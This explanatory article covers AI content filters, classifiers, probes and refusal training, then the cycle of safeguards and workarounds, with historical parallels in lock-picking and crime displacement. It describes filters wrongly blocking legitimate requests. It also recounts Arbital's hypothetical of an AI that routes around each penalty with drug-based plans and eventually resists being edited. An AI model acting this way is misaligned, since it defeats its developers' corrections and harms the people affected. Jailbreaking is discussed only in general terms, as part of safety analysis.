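# AI output filters and the cycle of safeguards and workarounds

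## What an AI filter is

An AI filter is a check outside an AI model that blocks or alters what goes into the model or what comes out. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text until it can produce a plausible reply to almost any request. Some of those replies could help a person build a weapon or harass a neighbour. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop particular uses or outputs, and filters are one kind. Users find requests that get past a filter, developers change the filter, and users look for new ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically develop new attacks on defences that used to work.

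### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user asks Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's current models, a research-level question about a virus. A set of classifiers checks the request first. A classifier is a program, usually a trained model, that sorts text into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that these checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads. A web search result or an attached file can therefore trigger a classifier even if the typed question is harmless.

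If no classifier flags the prompt, the model starts to write. Output checks can run on the finished answer or on each stretch of text as the model produces it, in which case the filter can stop an answer mid-sentence. Many commercial systems check both the prompt and the answer. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for instance, runs both through a group of classifiers.

The last step is to release the answer or block it, and blocking can take several forms. The virus question is probably dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. If so, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 5, which has weaker biology skills, and tells the user about the switch. If a user tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system gives no substitute answer. For Fable 5, another Anthropic model, the weaker model can continue from a half-written reply, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026)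 describe in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists five places where a developer can intervene: before the model, in the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words), in the model's training, while the model writes its answer, and after the answer. Checks before and after the model are clearly filters, whereas the system prompt and training act on the model itself.

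### Refusal training

A chatbot with every filter switched off will still refuse some requests, because its developer trained it to. In the simplest method, the developer collects sample requests with good replies and mixes in harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of the sample reply, given the request and the words before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making about 5% of the samples refusals was often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

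That is a good result for little effort, but it is weaker evidence about people who are trying to get past the refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three models. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components of the model, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected by developers with small edits. No method achieved all three, and the researchers caution against treating current methods as a reliable defence.

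Older refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and either comply or refuse. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has since moved to safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). This method penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, so the model can give a partial answer where it would once have refused outright. In OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer on dual-use prompts than its predecessor o3, and its remaining failures were less severe.

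A refusal and a filter block can look alike to a user, but the model writes a refusal itself, while a block comes from another program, which the developer can retune or replace overnight without changing the model. Anthropic's interface labels both "refusal", and Bricken and colleagues tell programmers to read a separate field to learn which classifier fired. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose files are public, gets its trained refusals but none of the developer's filters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a change that blurs the distinction a little, since GPT-6 Astra is trained so that it can refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as high risk.

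Developers now use these measures in layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, then classifiers, then offline detection, which looks for abuse outside the live exchange. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth, a strategy meant to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails.

### Word lists, classifiers and probes

The oldest and crudest filter is a word list, which blocks any text that contains a listed term. It takes little computing power and is predictable, but it misses harmful requests that avoid the listed words and blocks harmless ones that use them. Modern systems still use word lists, and "blocklist" is one of the reasons that Google's Gemini interface can return for rejecting an input.

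Trained classifiers are supposed to take context into account. A developer trains one on labelled examples, and it returns a category or a score for new text. Microsoft has used classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each at four severity levels. Training reduces the word-list problem but doesn't remove it. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that the harmless prompts its trained classifier wrongly flagged included figurative uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". The fault is common enough that researchers test for it with XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts in alarming language. One recent paper that uses it is *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026).

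Which text a classifier checks also matters. Some check only the request, and others only the answer. An answer that looks harmless alone can be harmful as a reply to a particular question, so Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that checks the two together.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations rather than on text. Activations are the long list of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each of a token's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over all the tokens and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only a small amount of computation.

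In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a full language model used as a classifier, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Sending uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model brought the error rate below that of either method alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since put such probes into live versions of Gemini. Anthropic uses a similar system, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

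Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker who can steer a model's words has much less control over its activations. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that, over the whole test set, probes did no better than the model's own refusals when set to raise the same number of false alarms. With its threshold set to suit harmless prompts containing alarming words, a linear probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak (a request phrased to get past an AI system's safeguards), while the model refused 4% of them. Probes did better on harmful requests framed as persuasion, where the best probes caught 26% and refusals caught under 5%.

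These findings are compatible, because a probe may match a classifier that needs more compute and still add little to a model that already refuses well. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Filter settings in Gemini

Google lets programmers who build on Gemini adjust its filters. Google's *Safety settings* lists five categories they can adjust: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreak prompts. The system rates the probability that each piece of text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the programmer chooses the level at which blocking starts.

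| Setting | Blocks text whose probability of being unsafe is |
|---|---|
| Off | (no blocking) |
| Block few | high |
| Block some | medium or high |
| Block most | low, medium or high |

The default filter setting for Gemini 2.5 and later models is Off because Google considers the models' own training sufficient for most uses. A few protections, such as those against content that endangers children, stay on regardless of the programmer's settings.

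Google's *Safety and content filters*, the guide for business customers, demonstrates the settings with sample code that tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The code puts every category on the strictest setting, and the filter blocks the answer. The sample output shows a medium rating for both the probability and the severity of harassment. The "Block few" setting would let the same insults through.

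Probability and severity are separate measures. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" describes a worse injury. Google's standard interface blocks text based on probability alone, while its business interface considers both measures by default.

Other products offer a coarser choice. Slack, the workplace messaging service, has three filter settings for its AI features (Maximum, Default and None), and administrators can choose a looser one if the filter interferes with legitimate work.

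### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A filter makes a false positive when it blocks a legitimate request or output, and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) uses the term "residual risk" for false negatives and counts both false positives and the delay that checking adds as "usability loss".

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks a request. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only a classifier that better separates harmful requests from legitimate ones can reduce both missed harm and mistaken blocks.

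Developers balance missed attacks against wrongful refusals differently, depending on which worries them more. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely benign but that the classifier blocked anyway. Retraining later allowed the company to narrow this margin. In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues instead fixed the refusal rate first. They set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks got through.

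When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate filter blocks will be legitimate. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so only about 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. The table adds two higher thresholds for the same invented filter.

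| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.5%) | 99 | 1 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.05%) | 90 | 10 | about 500 | about 15% |
| High (catches 70%, wrongly blocks 0.005%) | 70 | 30 | about 50 | about 58% |

The general rule comes from statistics and applies to any test for something rare. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), s the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and q the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is πs / (πs + (1 − π)q). For a given base rate, this share depends only on the ratio s/q, which is how many times likelier the filter is to block a harmful request than a legitimate one. *The Likelihood Ratio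 Wall* (2026), which concerns tools that predict violent reoffending, calculates that at a base rate of 1% the ratio must reach 99 before half of flags are correct. At a base rate of 100 in a million, the ratio must reach 9,999, while the filter in the example has a ratio of 198.

Whether a 2% hit rate is acceptable depends on what happens to blocked users. If they get a slightly weaker model's answer, 5,000 false positives may be acceptable for stopping 99 dangerous requests. A relay also helps, because the first check only passes suspicious cases on to the next, and users never notice its mistakes. Anthropic reports that its newer system refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, down from 0.38%. That is about 500 wrong refusals per million harmless requests, compared with 3,800 before.

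These rates depend on who labels the examples. In the *GLiGuard* error analysis, some of the classifier's "false positives" were prompts about covert poisoning and planned theft that the benchmark had labeled safe, so flagging them was arguably correct.

### Who tries to get round filters

A catch rate of 99% applies to a fixed set of requests, but people who are blocked can try again. Some look for a workaround, a way to get the blocked result despite the safeguard. Most of the evidence suggests that they mean no harm. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, 129 respondents said that they had jailbroken a chatbot to explore its boundaries, 121 for entertainment and 120 to get specific information. The jailbreakers tended to be younger, and slightly more of them were men.

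Some people who run into filters are doing legitimate work. A security engineer testing a company's network asks many of the same questions as someone trying to break into it. Anthropic runs verification programmes that give such users, and life scientists, looser filters. For everyone else, its help page suggests editing a blocked message and trying again, so rewording a request after a block is no sign of bad intent.

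Testers look for workarounds so they can report them, which is called red teaming. Developers hire some testers and pay others through bug bounties. The people interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) did red teaming mostly for fun and out of curiosity, though many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems openly.

There are also people who intend harm. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research, and cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It is hard to know how many such people use chatbots, because they have good reason to avoid surveys.

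## The window screen and the brick: what the cycle consists of

Suppose a man regularly climbs through an open kitchen window and takes food. The owner fits a screen over the window. The man comes back with a brick and gets in by breaking the screen and the pane beside it. The owner puts in stronger glass, so the man brings a crowbar and forces the frame.

The story is invented. Real window screens keep out insects, and Global Health NOW's *Window Screen* describes them as a first defence against mosquito-borne viruses such as West Nile and dengue. Screens work well partly because mosquitoes don't change their methods to get past them. The man with the brick is an adaptive attacker, someone who studies a safeguard and adjusts to it before trying to get past it.

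### Four steps and a causal condition

The safeguard cycle begins when someone puts a safeguard in place, here the window screen. A person it blocks then finds a workaround, the brick. The owner responds by fitting stronger glass, which is a patch, meaning a change to a safeguard in response to a known workaround. Someone then finds a new workaround, the crowbar, and the owner may patch again.

Each step in the cycle has to happen because of the one before. The brick belongs to the cycle because the man would not have looked for one if the window had stayed open. If he had a grudge and would have thrown it anyway, the broken window is vandalism unrelated to the screen. Likewise, new glass is a patch only if the owner bought it because of the brick, and not because the old pane was draughty.

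With AI filters, whether a request is a workaround depends on why the user worded it that way. Odd wording counts as one if the user chose it because a filter had blocked a plainer version, but not if the user wrote that way out of habit.

The cycle can also stop partway, after someone finds a workaround but before it is patched. In May 2026 The Spokesman-Review reported that the security company LayerX had told Anthropic weeks earlier about a loophole in Claude's safeguards, and that the loophole was still open. Closing it might have stopped some attacks on computer networks, but might also have stopped companies from using Claude to defend theirs.

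People in computer security often call this process whack-a-mole, as a threat analyst does in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* The comparison conveys the tedium but leaves out the causal link between a safeguard and the next workaround, because in the arcade game the next mole comes up whether or not the player hits the last one.

Sociologists described the pattern long before chatbots. Gary Marx of MIT presented an early version of *Ironies of Social Control* in 1974, and the paper's subtitle lists escalation among the ways authorities contribute to rule-breaking. In *Technology and Social Control* (2015), a later survey of the field, Marx argues that in a market economy every new control gives people an incentive to develop ways to defeat it. The result can be "a higher level of play without fundamentally altering the game". For instance, when police wear body armour, offenders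 respond with armour of their own and more powerful weapons.

Marx sorts workarounds by how they operate. Some break the control, like the device that let people bypass anti-theft ignition locks soon after the locks appeared. Others feed it false information, as when a drunk driver gets a sober friend to take the breath test that starts the car. Others only locate the control, as drivers do when they use radar detectors to find police radar. When the technology is too strong, people may target the people who control access to it. One thief who could not break a manufacturer's encryption had an affair with the person who held the codes, and embezzled millions.

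Patches vary as much. The title of Marx (2009), *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe*, refers to people who tried to beat the lie detector by stepping on a hidden tack, and to the patch of having them remove their shoes. A patch can also be a law, as in places that have banned radar detectors and products for falsifying drug tests. A person can then be guilty of owning the workaround without having broken the original rule.

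### Displacement and other side effects

A burglar stopped by a window screen may go next door instead. This is displacement, in which a blocked act moves to another target, place, time or method. The first owner sees no broken glass and has no reason to fit a stronger pane, so no cycle begins. The neighbour may be worse off, and Marx points out that people who can't afford protection may become victims more often because others can. How much crime moves this way is an empirical question.

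The two ideas overlap when the method changes but the goal stays the same. As car makers fitted better anti-theft devices, some thieves stopped attacking the ignition and began to rob drivers of their cars. The crime moved to a new method, but the thieves had also found a workaround, since they still got the cars. Similarly, a chatbot user might give up on a filtered system and download an open-weight model. The user gets the blocked answer, but the developer of the filtered system has nothing to patch.

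Unintended consequences are a much wider category. Window bars that keep thieves out can also trap the occupants in a fire. That harm is serious, but it doesn't come from anyone trying to get around the bars. A filter's false positives are also unintended consequences, because they harm people who weren't trying to get past the filter.

In risk compensation, the person who changes behaviour is the one the safeguard protects. A homeowner who trusts the screen might leave a purse on the windowsill. Under the heading of complacency, Marx describes a man in Los Angeles who was under house arrest with an electronic bracelet when he shot and killed his estranged wife. She had not reported his threats because she thought the bracelet kept her safe. A company might likewise give a chatbot access to customer records because it has bought a filter. Someone may later exploit that mistake, but the filter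 did not prompt anyone to look for a workaround.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a developer judges a filter by the share of known jailbreaks it blocks, and then trains it on those same jailbreaks. Even if nobody attacks the filter, its score will rise whether or not it gets better at blocking new jailbreaks.

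Goodhart's law describes one kind of workaround well. A classifier's score measures how harmful a text is, and an attacker who searches for harmful text with a low score makes that measure a target. The law doesn't explain the brick, because the screen wasn't measuring anything. It also covers only the failure of the measure, while the safeguard cycle includes what the developer does next.

### Arms races in nature

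*Arms races between and within species*, a 1979 paper by Dawkins and Krebs, describes a closer parallel in biology. An adaptation in predators can change which prey survive, so that the prey evolve a counter-adaptation, which then changes which predators survive. If this continues, the result may be runaway escalation.

The side with more at stake is more likely to lead. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle. A rabbit dies if the fox chasing it wins the race, but the fox only misses a meal if it loses, so selection acts more strongly on the rabbit. Something similar may hold for filters, since a bored user loses almost nothing by giving up, while someone with a lot to gain will keep trying.

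They also list several possible outcomes of a race. One side may drive the other extinct, or reach its own best state and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle into an arrangement that suits them, as flowers and bees have done. Or the race may keep cycling without ever settling. The term "arms race" therefore doesn't imply that things get worse forever, although people often use it that way when discussing AI.

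Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that a species has to keep evolving just to survive, because the species around it are evolving too. This is the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. A safeguard cycle may look like this, but it doesn't have to, since either side can pull ahead.

The main difference from both biological ideas is that people plan their moves. In evolution, variants arise by chance and some survive, over many generations, without any animal looking for a counter-adaptation. A person can examine a filter and try something else the same afternoon. The developer can plan too, and can pay red teamers to find a workaround before anyone uses it to do harm.

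### Nearest unblocked strategy

In all these examples, a person looks for the workaround. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is associated with a version in which the AI system finds it. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, describes a system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it organises files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it considers more options, including giving people heroin.

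The programmers notice the plan in time and add a penalty for giving humans heroin. The system then plans to use cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the prohibited list, it starts researching a drug not on the list. After they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do the job, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements for heroin. Each penalty blocks the plan the programmers had in mind. Eventually the system becomes too capable for them to edit if it resists, and it finds a way to alter human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

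The next plan tends to resemble the last because the penalty lowers one option's score and leaves the scoring rule otherwise unchanged. Suppose heroin scores 90 for happiness, cocaine 88 and jokes 30. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin's score to −10, so cocaine now ranks first.

Arbital states the pattern more generally. A system has a scoring rule, U₁, and its best-scoring plan is X₁. The programmers dislike X₁, so they add a penalty, P₁, to get a new rule, U₂. The system may behave well for a while. Once it can consider more options, the best-scoring plan under U₂ is X₂, which differs from X₁ only as much as needed to avoid P₁.

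The argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must search for whatever serves its goal, so that it tries the next option when one is blocked. Second, its domain must be too rich for the programmers to list every similar option. In noughts and crosses, they could check every square to confirm that no other does the same job as the centre, but nobody can check every chemical and every trick in the real world. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess is complicated too, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so it doesn't need an endless list of forbidden moves.

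Arbital finds the same behaviour in people who obey the letter of a law and ignore its spirit. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, a nearly identical one that is barely legal often replaces it. Many French firms, for instance, stop hiring at 49 employees because most workplace laws start to apply at 50.

In the discussion attached to the entry, a critic addressed as Paul agrees that patching a goal in this way would fail, but doubts that sensible developers would try it. He thinks the story is an argument against only one hopeless design, a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions. The reply is a bet that advanced systems of other designs would also turn out to maximise something over a rich set of options, once somebody worked out the details. Neither side offers evidence, but the exchange narrowed the claim, and the entry's author promised to state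 explicitly that it depends on maximising.

When an ordinary chatbot answers one question, the user is the one searching for a way past the developer's filter, not the chatbot. The three conditions fit the user rather well. A blocked user cares about getting the result and will try another route to it. The same request can be worded in a huge number of ways, and no developer has an exact definition of harmful text. So even if the critic is right about AI design, the argument gives some reason to expect workarounds close to whatever a filter has just blocked.

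Fair Observer's *No Guardrails in the Ocean, No Safeguards for AI*, an opinion piece from October 2026, blames the mathematics instead. It compares AI to water flowing around a guardrail, because AI models calculate with continuous quantities while a guardrail is either hit or not hit. That description of a guardrail fits a word list better than a modern filter, since a trained classifier also computes a continuous score. The comparison also leaves out the user, who can try again when an attempt fails.

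Arbital's remedy is to let the system use only approved kinds of plan, instead of every plan except the forbidden ones. In the burglar example, this would mean bricking up the window and letting only named guests in through the door. A general-purpose chatbot would lose much of its value under such a rule, because people use it for things its developer never thought to approve.

### When a safeguard reduces harm

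Whether the screen was worth fitting depends on how many people it deters and on what the others do. In a simple model, a person acts if the gain outweighs the drawbacks, which include effort, expense and the risk of getting caught.

Suppose 100 people might enter the house, with gains running from 1 to 100. Climbing through the open window involves 5 units of trouble on the same scale, so the 95 people with gains of 6 or more go in. The screen raises the trouble to 40, because entering now takes a brick and makes a noise, and only the 60 people with gains of 41 or more still enter. If each entry used to do 10 units of harm and now does 20 because of the broken window, total harm rises from 950 to 1,200 even though 35 fewer people enter.

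The table continues the story with two more invented rounds.

| Situation | Cost of entry | People who enter | Harm per entry | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open window | 5 | 95 | 10 | 950 |
| Screen, passed with a brick | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Stronger glass, passed with a crowbar | 70 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Stronger glass, after someone lends out the crowbar | 20 | 80 | 30 | 2,400 |

If N(c) is the number of people whose gain exceeds the cost c, and h is the harm per entry, total harm is N(c) × h. Raising the cost from c₁ to c₂ reduces total harm only if h₂/h₁ is smaller than N(c₁)/N(c₂). For the screen, N(c₁)/N(c₂) is 95/60, or about 1.58. Ignoring the screen's price, it would have been worth fitting if harm per entry had stayed below about 15.8.

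A safeguard that people get round may still have done some good. A visitor who sees 60 broken windows will probably conclude that the screen was useless, because the 35 people who gave up left no trace. Similarly, a published jailbreak proves that a workaround exists, but it doesn't show how many people met the filter and stopped. The model shows how Jeff Crume, an engineer quoted by IBM, could be right to call AI safeguards a losing battle that is still worth fighting.

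Harm can also rise when attempts fall, and car theft may be an example. *Security Risks of Biometrics* (Schneier, 2005) discusses a news report from Malaysia about a gang that cut off a man's finger to get past the fingerprint lock on his Mercedes. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, had already argued that carjackings rose in countries such as Russia where ignitions had become very hard to hot-wire. He writes that total thefts may have fallen, but drivers became less safe. He gives no figures, so the example supports the model's logic but doesn't show how often this happens. Marx reports a similar pattern at the US-Mexico border, where tighter enforcement led migrants to cross through more dangerous desert and more of them died.

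The people who still enter also have more to gain, 70.5 on average compared with 53 before the screen. Suppose that only the ten people with the highest gains would do anything worse than steal food. The screen stops none of them, though it cuts entries by more than a third. If most people who try to jailbreak chatbots are curious or bored, as the survey of users suggests, a filter could likewise greatly reduce attempts but have little effect on serious misuse.

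The last row of the table matters more for AI than for houses because anyone can copy a piece of text, while a crowbar can be in only one place at a time. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, everyone else may need only a few seconds to paste it. A patch that stops the published version from working makes a bypass take more effort again, even if a skilled attacker could find another.

A defender can also reduce the gain. Marx calls this target devaluation, and his examples include car radios that stop working when stolen. Taking 35 off everybody's gain would keep out the same number of people as adding 35 to the cost, without giving anyone a reason to bring a brick. Passing a blocked question to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, may reduce the gain a little, since someone who succeeds with a jailbreak then gains only the difference between the two models' answers. But Marx warns that a thief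 who finds the radio useless may set fire to the car out of frustration.

The model's weakest assumption is that the safeguard doesn't change what people gain from entering. Marx lists "human contrariness" among the motives for defeating controls, and many of the surveyed users had jailbroken a chatbot to explore its boundaries, so the filter was part of the attraction for them. If the screen drew 36 newcomers who wanted to see whether they could get past it, 96 people would enter the house, one more than when the window was open.

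## Locks, windows and whether blocked crime moves elsewhere

The man who comes back with a brick fits the common belief that a barrier only provokes a stronger attack. Physical crime is a good place to test this belief because criminologists have spent decades measuring what happens around a target after someone makes it harder to attack. A much older public quarrel over English locks is also useful, because lock-makers went through several rounds of the safeguard cycle in a few years while most burglars took no part.

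### The lock controversy of 1851

At the start of 1851, the two most trusted locks in England were Bramah's, first patented in 1785, and Chubb's "detector" lock of 1818, which showed its owner if someone had tried to pick it. A newspaper item from that year, reprinted in the magazine Cabinet (2006), says people had thought both "quite as impregnable as Gibraltar". Bramah & Co. kept a padlock in its shop window in Piccadilly and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument that opened it. In *The spectacle of security*, a history of lock-picking contests, Churchill (2015) found only one challenger before 1851, who failed after a week.

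Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London to represent the American lock-maker Day & Newell at the Great Exhibition. On 22 July, in front of eleven witnesses, he opened a Chubb lock on the door of a strong-room in Westminster. According to the witnesses' letter, printed in Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), he opened the lock within 25 minutes and then relocked it in seven. Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock* instead describes those seven minutes as a second picking.

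The Bramah padlock took much longer. Three arbitrators gave Hobbs 30 days and access only to the keyhole and the hasp. He began on 24 July, lost some time to an argument over the terms, and showed two of the arbitrators the open lock on 23 August. They put his working time at 51 hours over 16 days. He had nearly succeeded on his fifth visit, but an instrument slipped. Once he had made a better one, he needed only an hour or two.

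Bramah & Co. paid the money but complained that nobody had watched Hobbs work, and that a burglar could not have fixed his apparatus to an iron door without being discovered. When the firm took the forty-year-old padlock apart, it found iron parts where its newer locks had steel, and a keyhole three times too large. It corrected the faults and put an improved lock in the window with the same reward. Hobbs and Dodd claim that the firm withdrew this second challenge when somebody applied. The firm's representative replied in a later edition that it had displayed the lock for four months and removed it only to stop "the impertinent applications of men and boys".

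Chubb patched its lock too, adding parts that defeated the instruments Hobbs had used. Hobbs and Dodd thought a skilled person could still get round the change because the underlying weakness remained. Other inventors also worked on new locks, and patent applications for locks rose in the 1850s, although a new patent law had also encouraged them. Hobbs now had locks of his own to defend, and in 1854 Chubb's foreman, John Goater, publicly picked one of them. Hobbs answered that it was a cheap model and that he had already disclosed and fixed the flaw. The same year, Hobbs failed to open a rival's lock within a 24-hour limit.

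Burglars seem to have learned very little from all this. George Price, a safe-maker, made "numerous enquiries" in the 1850s and could not find one thief who had picked a good modern lock. A decade later he examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found that two involved lock-picking. The thieves in the great railway bullion robbery of 1855 opened safes with Chubb locks by copying the keys. The gang that robbed a jeweller in Cornhill, in the City of London, in 1865 forced the door of the safe and left the lock alone.

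Churchill argues that the contests may have made the Cornhill burglary easier. They tested locks too harshly by allowing 16 days alone with a lock, which no burglar gets, and too gently by banning force. Makers competed to stop picking and neglected the safes around the locks. The thieves' workaround had always been available, and nothing suggests that better locks made them more violent.

### The dispute over publishing weaknesses

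Some people thought Hobbs should have kept quiet. The Times feared that lock-picking would spread among "a class where perfection in the operation is not at all to be desired", and some journalists left his method out of their reports. Hobbs and Dodd replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them", so secrecy mostly harmed honest owners. They compared the case with exposés of watered-down milk, which had taught dairymen nothing new but put their customers on guard.

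Edward Cowper, one of the three arbitrators, gave a second argument for their book. Its editor, Charles Tomlinson, had asked him whether to explain the defects of English locks to the general public, and Cowper said yes, because inventors would then have a reason to fix them.

Hobbs had locks to sell, which is a reason to be cautious about his side's confidence. A writer in Fraser's Magazine pointed out, awkwardly for both sides, that the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, but hardly anyone had noticed until Hobbs made it famous. Demonstrating a weakness during the Great Exhibition was therefore rather different from publishing it in a reference work, even if the information was the same.

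The publicity did little visible harm. In 1853 the Wolverhampton Chronicle, Chubb's local newspaper, reported that no one had yet committed a robbery by picking a Chubb lock, and Price's enquiries support this. Inventors responded, as Cowper had hoped. Chubb's sales revenue roughly doubled during the 1850s, helped by a growing economy and customers who wanted the latest model.

But Hobbs's method required his tools and skill, and thieves had easier ways in. Anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot, and people who want to misuse the chatbot don't have an easier way to do it. The good outcome in 1851 is therefore only weak evidence about the effects of publishing jailbreaks.

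### Target hardening and Ekblom's arms race

Criminologists use the term target hardening for making a target physically harder to attack, for example by strengthening locks, windows and counters. It is one technique within situational crime prevention, which changes the settings in which crimes happen rather than trying to reform the people who commit them. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, credits target hardening with substantial falls in robbery at post offices, convenience stores and banks.

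The British criminologist Paul Ekblom asked how long such gains can last. In *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?* (1999), he describes crime prevention as an arms race. Offenders adapt to each measure, and social and technical change keeps giving them new opportunities, so a measure that works now may become obsolete. He concludes that prevention has to adapt too, and looks to nature and warfare for ideas.

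This claim is more modest than the belief that barriers only provoke stronger attacks. A lock that thieves learn to beat after ten years may have prevented ten years of thefts. Clarke takes a similar view. He expects offenders to test new defences where the stakes are high, and sometimes to defeat them, but says that a measure's limited life is "not a counsel of despair". People choosing between measures can weigh how long each lasts against its price.

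How quickly a security measure loses its effect can depend on how it is introduced. In the 1960s, West Germany made steering-column locks compulsory for all cars on the road. Car theft fell and was still lower decades later. Britain required the locks only on new cars, so thieves moved to older ones. This kept them in practice while they gradually worked out how to defeat the new locks and taught beginners what they had learned. Clarke suggests that the German change deprived beginners of experienced thieves to learn from almost overnight, but he allows that the German locks may simply have been better made.

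Barriers can provoke worse attacks, though Clarke describes such cases as occasional. After the New York subway fitted bulletproof glass to its token booths, some attackers set the booths on fire.

It is also easy to mistake a new type of crime for a workaround. The London Underground modified its ticket machines to reject a crude type of fake coin, and soon afterwards a new type appeared. Officials assumed that the same people had adapted, but Clarke and his colleagues found that the new fakes were turning up at different stations from the old ones, which suggested a different group of offenders. The new type might have appeared even if the Underground had done nothing about the first.

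### What reviews of displacement have found

In 1994, René Hesseling reviewed 55 studies of whether blocked crime moves elsewhere. Clarke reports that Hesseling found no displacement in 22 of them, and that in the other 33 the displaced crime never offset the whole reduction.

The best-known count of how often blocked crime moves elsewhere is in Guerette and Bowers (2009), *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. Of more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention projects, 102 allowed some check on whether crime had moved. One evaluation could cover several nearby areas or other types of crime, so the 102 yielded 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them.

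In 27%, crime also fell somewhere the project had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. This may happen because offenders don't know exactly where a measure applies, or because they decide a whole district is no longer worth the effort. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the effects, when crime had moved, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the original fall.

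Reviews of other kinds of intervention had similar results. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) looked at policing concentrated on particular places and concluded that displacement is "far from inevitable" and that diffusion is more likely. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas, where crime has more room to move without leaving the study area. Displacement was uncommon in those studies too.

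These counts have important limits. *Appendix A* from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American organisation that publishes guides for police, explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a looser standard than proof. The 26% is also a share of observations, so a few extra burglaries count as much as a large rise in crime.

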